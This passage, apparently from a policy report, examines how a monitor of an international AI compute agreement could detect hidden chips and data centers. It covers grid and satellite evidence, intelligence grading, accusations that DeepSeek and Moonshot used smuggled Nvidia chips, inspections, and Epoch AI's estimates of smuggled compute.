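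Grid records produce false alarms too. Large refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock draw power about as steadily as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and individual mines of up to 500 megawatts. They also cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, with a range of 335 to 1,325. That estimate probably leaves out many in China. A small AI site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

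The monitor also has to get the records, which a utility could share under an agreement. Otherwise, Wasil and colleagues note, a government could obtain them through espionage. A state could keep a site out of the records by giving it its own power plant (xAI partly powered Colossus this way), but the plant would be visible from above, so grid records and images are useful together.

### Fewer images of the country that matters most

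There is much less public evidence about China's data centers than about America's. In September 2026, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. American sites often have searchable permits that list every generator. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied partly on company disclosures and a local government announcement. Chinese officials could have withheld either if they had wanted to keep the site secret.

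Epoch AI's published error rates may also be too low for China, because most of the sites in the database are American. In China, substations are often indoors and the chips are harder to identify. A monitor could test whether the error rates hold there by estimating the power of several declared Chinese sites from images alone, then comparing the results with meter readings. The monitor would need separate evidence of who owns the chips. For example, Epoch AI can estimate the computing power of the Ulanqab site but says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

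## Grading secret intelligence and checking sites in person

Satellite images and trade records may show that a data center exists, but they rarely show who ordered it or why. To learn that, a monitor usually needs testimony or a message from someone involved. Such evidence is often secret, so the monitor may have to judge it without seeing it.

### What insiders and intercepts can add

Intelligence services recruit human sources and intercept calls and messages. Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing on their own initiative, perhaps to a regulator or a newspaper. All three can supply facts that open sources seldom contain, such as what the buyers intended, whether a ministry gave the order and where the chips are now.

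Private messages are good evidence of intent. Gerut describes an exchange from the American case in which three men allegedly ordered servers through fake Thai buyers. In March 2024 one of them drafted a pitch for partners who could help move Nvidia chips to China. Another replied within half an hour that the draft must not mention China, because that would attract the American government's attention. The messages, if genuine, show that the men knew they were breaking the rules. Showing that the Chinese government was involved would require a similar message to or from an official.

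An insider can also describe rooms that satellites can't photograph. By 1986, spy planes and satellites had photographed Israel's Dimona nuclear site for decades, but its plutonium plant was underground. That year Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the site, gave the Sunday Times about 60 photographs he had taken inside. Nuclear scientists who studied his account concluded that Israel might have enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought.

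The more people work at a secret site, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. If each independently had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 18 percent for a staff of 20 and 87 percent for a staff of 200. Real employees do not act independently, since one arrest can frighten a whole team into silence, and they may not know that the work is forbidden.

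Insiders can be wrong or dishonest. Some invent stories for money or asylum, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did. Intercepted messages can also mislead, because people boast and guess in private, and a state that suspects someone is listening can plant false messages.

### When a government shares only its conclusion

Suppose a government tells a monitor that State X has 50,000 chips in a tunnel. The claim is strong evidence if it comes from an engineer who worked there and counted the racks. It adds almost nothing if an analyst inferred the number from a transformer order that the monitor has already found, because the monitor would be counting the same order twice. The monitor cannot tell from the claim alone how the government got the number.

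The monitor also can't tell how old the information is or whether other analysts disagreed. If the informant later turns out to have lied, the monitor won't know which of its own judgments to revise.

Governments have good reasons to withhold details, because a detail may identify an informant or reveal a tapped phone. But they can often share more than a conclusion, for example by describing the source's access without giving a name, or by letting two or three of the monitor's staff read the original. A location is often the most useful detail to share, because the monitor can check it without having to trust the informant.

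The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has no spies of its own, has long experience judging secret intelligence supplied by states. In a November 2011 report on Iran, the agency said that one state had given it more than a thousand pages of documents about suspected weapons work, and that more than ten states in all had provided information. Its staff compared this material with the agency's own findings from inspections, interviews and research, and judged it credible overall. Iran called the documents forgeries.

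Iran could fairly complain that it had to answer accusations based on documents it could not fully examine, because some states did not let the agency hand over copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency until 2009, urged those states to allow it.

The agency was in a stronger position with North Korea because it had its own measurements. In 1992 its inspectors took samples suggesting that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency's board saw American satellite images of two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the extra separation. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites. The images came from a rival government, but the samples gave the board a reason to take them seriously. An AI agency would also need its own evidence, because the United States and China would be both its main suppliers of intelligence and its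 main suspects.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Analysts in NATO countries grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
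| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on how well the report fits with other information. A good source can pass on a doubtful rumor (B4), and a habitual liar can say something that is probably true (E2). F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. A whistleblower with no track record starts at F, even if the story is accurate. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from a source known to be independent.

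In practice, people find it hard to assign the two grades independently. J. D. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied ratings from a US Army field exercise and found that the great majority paired matching levels, such as B with 2. Samet (1975) asked Army officers what the grades meant and found that their answers differed widely. The officers also gave more weight to the number than to the letter when judging whether a report was true.

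Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) ran two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. Each analyst saw every combination of letter and number, some of them twice, and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. The further apart the letter and number were, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. Labeling the information as classified made no significant difference.

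These experiments were small, and the two later studies tested how people interpret grades, not how consistently they assign them. Still, they suggest that a monitor should record the reasons for a grade as well as a code such as B4, for instance that the source worked in the building until May and that two of the source's three earlier reports proved correct.

### Several reports from one origin

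When one claim reaches a monitor by several routes, it can look as if several sources have confirmed it. Analysts call this circular reporting. Suppose a monitor thinks an accusation has a 20 percent chance of being true, then receives three reports, each three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. The chance rises to 87 percent if the reports are independent, but only to 43 percent if all three repeat one informant.

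To check whether reports share a source, the monitor should trace each one back to the person or instrument that first observed the fact. Listing the reports by date, along with whom each one cites, will expose simple copying. Shared mistakes are also a good clue, because two witnesses are unlikely to misspell a name in the same way. If the sources are secret, the monitor can ask two governments to compare them privately and say only whether they overlap.

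Even independent reports may describe the same chips. In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months. American prosecutors later alleged that $510 million of Supermicro servers had reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products, so the amounts may overlap. Together, the two accounts strengthen the evidence of smuggling, but adding their amounts could count some servers twice.

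### The claims that DeepSeek used banned chips

In June 2025 an unnamed US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, had "large volumes" of H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. The official would not say whether it had succeeded, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the export ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that another company's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

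Journalists first reported the claim about Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand of the chips and that they had been smuggled into China as dismantled servers.

Bloomberg and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* both relayed the story, so a monitor who collected all three articles would still have only one origin for the accusation. The six people may not be independent either, since several could have heard the story from the same colleague. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips*, Nvidia called such a scheme "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of one, but that it pursued every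 tip.

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior Trump administration official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips and, according to Virginia Business, to say that it had used Huawei's.

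Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticized American export controls in general terms but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

Reuters described the official's statement as confirmation of its earlier story, but outsiders could not tell whether the statement was independent. The government might have had its own intercepts or satellite images, or the official might have been repeating what the six people knew. The mention of Inner Mongolia is weak evidence that the government had separate information, because an analyst who already knew where DeepSeek's data center was could have guessed that location.

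Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published on November 12, 2026, provided much better evidence. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start as computer-generated random values. The pattern of those values depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of the pattern survive training. Will DePue, the report's author, searched for the settings that would reproduce the traces in published models. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, released in April 2026, matched the Blackwell B200 or B300, and the larger V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300.

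The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It does not depend on secret sources, and other researchers can check it because the weights are public. It shows which chip produced the starting values, which makes it likely, but not certain, that the same kind of chip did the training. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 chips and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500, roughly in line with the "several thousand" that the six people described.

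| Claim | Public evidence | Credibility for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had access to Blackwells | Published weights, plus unnamed sources | 1 |
| It trained V4 on them | The same, with one further inference | 2 |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | One unnamed official | 3 |
| Smugglers brought them in as dismantled servers | Six unnamed people | 3 |
| The Chinese government directed or knew of the purchases | None in these reports | Nothing to grade |

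Every unnamed person would get the letter F, because an outsider knows nothing about their records. The smuggling story also may not explain everything, because The Decoder says the scheme relied on small eight-chip servers, while GB200s and GB300s usually come in much larger racks. If V4-Pro's fingerprint is right, DeepSeek may have had a second source of chips or used some outside China.

The chips' location helps determine whether anyone broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that American officials worried about a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries. Unemployment Labs stresses that the fingerprint shows neither where the chips were nor whether anyone violated export controls.

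It now looks unlikely that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips. Besides the fingerprint evidence, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. If he meant 2026, he expected deliveries to start months after V4 came out.

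The US government has not published the intelligence behind its claim. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100* (2026) dates the approval to 2025, so the panel was not responding to the official's statement in February. China's foreign ministry responded to the news by again accusing the United States of abusing export controls.

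An accusation against another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was easier to assess because a named official made it publicly and specified a chip and a country. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In November Unemployment Labs matched Kimi K3 to the GB200 or GB300, which supports his claim about the chip but not his claim about Thailand.

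### What an inspector can establish on the day

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Officials can visit before approving an export to see whether the buyer is a real company with room for the equipment, or afterward to count the machines. If inspectors can choose which machines to test, they can establish that particular servers were present and working that day. They can also interview staff and copy records.

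Inspectors do not have to test every machine. If 5 percent of the servers on a long list are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. These figures assume that inspectors notice any missing server in their sample, which a good replica could prevent.

A site check covers only the servers on the list. It may also fail to identify the real user, because customers can rent the chips remotely through an intermediary. If visits are a year apart, a state could also divert 770 H100s the day after an inspection and complete a training run of 10^24 operations in a month.

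Company inspections may have a different purpose. Epoch AI mentions a $120 million order arranged by a broker who called himself William. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes 2,400 chips from William's dealings in its list of smuggling allegations.

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. Data centers could use both, but staff need to open racks for repairs, so the monitor would have to review many legitimate openings. The Decoder reports that Nvidia is developing a way to track the location of Blackwell and later chips, which could let inspectors detect remotely that a server had moved.

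End-use checks also need cooperation and staff. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that American agents went with Singaporean police to check Megaspeed in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. The Trump administration has requested 1,077 positions for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, which Gerut says would double the export control workforce.

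### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, in the largest chip-smuggling case so far. They allege that Liaw and others sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that passed them on to China, and that the defendants misled auditors. The table converts the amounts in the case, which support different claims, to H100-equivalents at the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures.

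| What prosecutors allege | Value | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| The pass-through company bought the servers | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| Most of the servers went to China | At least about $1.25 billion | At least about 70,000 |
| Specific servers reached China in April and May 2025 | $510 million | 29,000 |

The claim that the defendants smuggled $2.5 billion of servers into China therefore goes further than the indictment. Prosecutors argue that most of the servers must have gone elsewhere because the company lacked the capacity to store or use so many. An inspector could test that argument by measuring the company's floor space and power supply, but finding the servers in China would require evidence from inside the country.

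Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Gerut, prosecutors had not charged Supermicro itself as of May 2026, but the company was conducting an internal investigation and had received a second subpoena from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

American officials were suspicious long before the public knew of the case. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company well before the indictment. A count of public prosecutions at the end of 2025 would have missed the largest case.

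## Estimating how much compute has gone unseen

The number of chips in known smuggling cases could be higher or lower than the true total, because some of those chips may never have reached China and the count leaves out smugglers who were never caught. An analyst estimating the total has to correct for both problems, and the correction for uncaught smugglers is largely guesswork.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed public attempt to estimate unseen compute. Its researchers listed 12 alleged cases of diversion to China, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89 percent of the total. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the cases.

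Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving the supply chain and one based on chips reaching buyers. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. The interval depends on the ranges that the researchers chose for the inputs, so poorly chosen ranges would make it unreliable.

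### From alleged cases to a total

The calculation for diversion is

total smuggled = alleged chips × accuracy ÷ detection rate

Accuracy is the share of the alleged chips that smugglers actually moved to China. The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that has been publicly reported. Epoch AI's median values are 80 percent for accuracy and about 25 percent for detection. With 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged, the estimated total smuggled is 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

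Epoch AI's own median is only 530,000, mainly because Epoch also discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that China received between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed. The table uses the middle of each range.

| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
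| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 192,000 |

Starting from 192,000, the same formula gives about 614,000. The starting figure would have to be about 166,000 to give 530,000, which would be the case if roughly a quarter of the Megaspeed chips went to China instead of half. Epoch AI's simulation may use mostly low values for the Megaspeed case, or it may discount the smaller cases too.

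The detection rate matters far more than any other input.

| Detection rate | Total without case discounts | Total with case discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 614,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 256,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 192,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 80 to 10 percent multiplies the estimate by eight. Raising accuracy from 61 to 94 percent, the range Epoch AI gives, only increases the discounted total from 468,000 to 722,000.

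Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, a crucial input to its estimate: 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The footnote's median, 24.5 percent, is the geometric mean of 10 and 60, so the model may use that range. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, because both ranges start at 10 percent, which gives a high-end total of about 1.5 million.

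### From black-market vendors to a total

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this approach from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) used it to estimate smuggling in 2024.

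Grunewald and Fist based their vendor count on a Wall Street Journal investigation that found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips, 25 of whom the reporters contacted directly. Some of these sellers might have no chips or run several online shops, and others might not advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist therefore assumed that the true number could be half or double, and used a range of 38 to 150. For 2025, when journalists published fewer counts, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200.

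Both groups assumed that each vendor sells roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives 117,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000 for 2024. The full simulation gives a higher total because a few very large vendors pull the average above the midpoint. For the months in 2025 when the United States had banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, Epoch AI allowed for even larger vendors because the Financial Times had reported that one sold almost $400 million of chips.

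The sales figure is the weakest part of this estimate. When Grunewald and Fist averaged the news reports, they got only about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of their range. Using 200 instead of 1,560 would cut the 2024 total from 143,000 to about 18,000. They chose a higher figure because reporters had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, so the typical vendor may sell fewer chips than the reports suggest.

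Online listings provide a rough check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards on three Chinese websites. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing matched the average for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips at the end of 2024. But only some sellers stated their stock, and some of the listings are probably fake.

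Epoch AI's resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Its combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is slightly too confident because the interval implies a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

### How independent the two estimates are

If two independent methods give similar answers, each makes the other more credible. Here the methods have very few specific chips in common, since the five cases that appear in both of Epoch AI's lists total only about 9,000 H100-equivalents.

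The larger problem is that both estimates depend on what the same few newspapers could discover. Reporters find smugglers who advertise, talk or end up in court. A buyer who avoids such smugglers would be missing from both the list of cases and the count of vendors. Epoch AI tries to correct for this by assuming that 82 percent of chips pass through the open black market, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. But schemes with middlemen are also the easiest to discover, so it isn't surprising that the known cases involve them.

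Epoch AI's method for combining the estimates also depends on them being independent. It averaged random draws from the two simulations, with more weight on diversion. When the draws are independent, a very high value from one simulation is usually averaged with an ordinary value from the other, so the average varies less than either. If both estimates are wrong for the same reason, such as a type of smuggling that reporters never see, their errors do not cancel out.

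The last row of this table shows the opposite extreme, in which both estimates are always too high or too low together. It assumes weights of 60 percent for diversion and 40 percent for resale.

| Estimate | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's combination | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
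| Combination with fully shared errors | 598,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |

Independent draws with the same 60–40 weights nearly reproduce Epoch AI's published result. Averaging therefore raised the median by about 60,000 and narrowed the interval at both ends. The median rose because both simulations produce a few very large totals, which pull up any average that includes them. The right estimate is probably somewhere between the last two rows, and a cautious monitor would use the wider interval.

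### Borrowing a detection rate from tax evasion

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its 25 percent estimate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It considers these better models than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can usually trace earlier deals through the accounts, whereas a seized drug shipment reveals much less about previous shipments.

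That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to 25 percent. Researchers can estimate how much tax evasion goes unnoticed because tax authorities audit random samples of taxpayers. For corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, who examined them unusually closely. The extra fraud this exposed let the researchers estimate that ordinary scrutiny detects about a third of fraud. No one has done anything similar for AI chips, but a government could, for example, inspect 200 randomly chosen foreign buyers of Nvidia servers.

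Using a single detection rate for every case is also questionable. Dividing by 25 percent assumes that three chips remain hidden for every one found, whether the case is a huge scheme or a student carrying a few chips in a suitcase. Large schemes are probably easier to notice because they need more staff, money and warehouse space. If investigators detect half of the volume in schemes as large as Supermicro and Megaspeed but only 10 percent of the rest, then with Epoch AI's accuracy and the discounted cases, the total would be about 498,000, with 258,000 from large schemes and 240,000 from small ones. That is close to Epoch AI's 530,000, but it implies a very different problem, in which nearly half of the chips arrive in small batches.

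A monitor with two separate lists of cases can estimate the detection rate from their overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

If journalists found 20 schemes, customs officers found 15, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 schemes. The two lists contain 30 different schemes, so the detection rate would be 50 percent. The method fails if one list draws on the other. Reporters often learn of schemes from court papers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The method also misses any scheme that neither group can detect, which might include a state program.

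### Rival estimates

CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have made the main competing estimates. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100-equivalents to compare all three estimates.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

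The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54 percent higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were powerful Blackwells.

The intervals overlap heavily, but this is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because all three rely on the CNAS assumptions about vendors. Epoch AI built its resale estimate on the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and added a simulation for 2025. Unlike Epoch AI's interval, which is too narrow, ChinaTalk's is too wide unless both years' errors go in the same direction, because it adds the two years' low ends together and their high ends together.

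The CNAS researchers' estimates also show how hard this is. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought that if smugglers made a concerted effort, there was a 50 percent chance they would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times that number. In the 2025 paper, they gave a 75 percent chance that small purchases through shell companies were the only major route in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were also diverting large orders. The remaining 5 percent covered the possibility that the whole framework was wrong. Allegations of very large orders by single companies now dominate Epoch AI's list, though much of that trade took place in 2025.

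ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total AI compute from how much the country's AI models need for training and use. The result, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of all chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented abroad. The match is weak evidence about the amount smuggled, because the count would be 2.3 million if nothing had been smuggled and 3.3 million if the amount were double ChinaTalk's estimate. Both are well within ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

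### When new cases come to light

Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its data on chip owners on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Its *Geopolitics of AI* still listed the same figures in September, alongside the group's study of Malaysian trade. That study is useful here because its evidence doesn't come from journalists, but it covers only one route, so it can't provide a total.

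Grunewald relays a much larger allegation, reported in November and based on two people who know the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more than the total of about 157,000 chips across all 12 cases on Epoch AI's list. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 were Megaspeed's. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) adds that the network supplied either chips or remote access to them, and that a broadcast account of the deals did not establish how much hardware physically entered China.

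If the allegation is accurate, it supports Epoch AI's view that most smuggling was still undetected in April. But the estimated total should not necessarily rise in proportion, because Epoch AI's method already includes an allowance for unseen cases, and a newly discovered case may be part of it. For example, in the discounted calculation, about 154,000 of the 614,000 H100-equivalents are counted as real and detected, a detection rate of 25 percent. Suppose investigators then confirm another 100,000. Dividing the new detected figure of 254,000 by the same 25 percent would raise the total to about 1 million. If the new chips were already among the 460,000 presumed unseen, the total should stay at 614,000 and the detection rate should rise to 41 percent.

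A surprisingly large case should usually change both numbers, since it is also evidence that the analyst underestimated how large hidden schemes can be. ChinaTalk reports that the Supermicro news alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. An estimate can also fall sharply when a case weakens. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Removing that case would cut the discounted total of 614,000 by about 180,000, over three times the amount counted for Megaspeed, because the formula multiplies every alleged chip by 3.2.

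### Subtracting known chips from production

An analyst can estimate unseen compute without a detection rate by subtracting the chips with known owners from the number that factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten use their figure of about a million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They still consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal.

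The result is very sensitive to errors because it is a small difference between two large numbers. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its count of Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was only 5 percent of the total but more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute ever smuggled into China. Records may also list a smuggled chip under its declared buyer, and the subtraction would then treat it as accounted for.

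*Introducing Plan A* expects that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. This is consistent with a 25 percent detection rate for smuggled chips, because the 98.5 percent is a share of all chips, most of which were never smuggled. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million and 75 percent of those went unnoticed, the unnoticed chips would make up about 2.5 percent of the world's compute. To trace 98.5 percent, the two governments would have to find some of these unnoticed chips, with the help of company records that both had agreed to open.

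### From a national total to one government

Epoch AI's estimate covers chips that reached anyone in China, including private companies, universities and resellers with unsold stock. It is good evidence that a large black market exists and that a ministry could have bought from it, but it doesn't show that any ministry did. None of the three estimates breaks down the total by type of owner. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* provides more direct evidence of a link to the state, although a state-owned company's network may also serve private customers.

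In the same article, Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is a fair description on a global scale, since 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, but by Epoch AI's estimate it is also about a third of the compute in China.

Under a strict agreement, even 770 H100-equivalents, about 0.12 percent of the total, would matter, because that is the number needed to complete a forbidden training run in a month. A monitor cannot use the national estimate to determine whether a government has a stock of that size, or even one of 50,000. But the estimate can cast doubt on an extreme accusation. A claim that a Chinese ministry held 2 million smuggled H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would exceed the top of Epoch AI's interval for the whole country, so the accuser would need strong separate evidence.

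Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate does not apply to a state program either, because it describes a trade in which many sellers need to find customers. If a monitor has found no state-held chips, multiplying its count by four gives an estimate of zero, however large the hidden stock is. To estimate what it could have missed, the monitor would need to know how often its methods detect state programs that are trying to hide.

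## Learning from past accusations of secret weapons programs

No state has yet had to hide AI chips from a treaty partner, so nobody knows how often a state that tried would get caught. The closest comparison is with nuclear and biological weapons programs, about which governments and inspectors have made many accusations and sometimes learned later whether they were right.

| Case | Claim or prevailing view | Main evidence | What turned out to be true | What could have corrected the view sooner |
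|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear program, 1990 | Iraq would probably have no bomb until the late 1990s | No sign of a coordinated program | Iraq was much closer than almost anyone had thought | Inspections outside the declared sites |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1979 | Washington suspected a weapons accident; Moscow blamed tainted meat | An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory | Washington was right, and the program was larger than outsiders knew | Victims' addresses and wind records |
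| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | North Korea said it had separated plutonium once | Its own declaration | It had done so several times | Earlier inspections |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998 | Tunnels might hide a reactor | Satellite images and excavated soil | The tunnels were unfinished and empty | An earlier visit |
| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program (moderate confidence) and had biological and chemical weapons (high confidence) | Aluminum tubes, one defector, tanker trucks | It had no active program | Rocket specifications; an interview with the defector |
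| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | Iran was building a secret nuclear site (stated as fact) | An exile group's statement, then satellite images | It was a uranium enrichment plant | A duty to declare plants before building them |
| Libya, 2003 | A ship was carrying centrifuge parts | Intelligence on a smuggling network | The parts were aboard, and Libya gave up its program | Checks on the factory's customers |
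| Syria, 2007 | Syria was building a reactor (high confidence) for weapons (low confidence) | Photographs from inside the building | Inspectors later agreed about the reactor; nobody proved its purpose | The photographs, which came six years after construction began |
| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | Iran was building a secret enrichment plant (stated as fact) | Several years of intelligence | Iran admitted the plant but disputed its purpose | Earlier access |

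### Two programs that outsiders underestimated

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research center about twice a year and checked the material Iraq had declared. In other buildings at the same center, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. American intelligence agencies also missed most of this work. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. This account comes from the 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed.

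After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed that Iraq had tried several methods of enriching uranium at once. One used giant electromagnets, a technique from the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete, so few people had been looking for the equipment.

The agencies had underestimated Iraq's biological weapons even more. They had thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165. Trade evidence helped force the admission. In early 1995, United Nations inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. That August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected.

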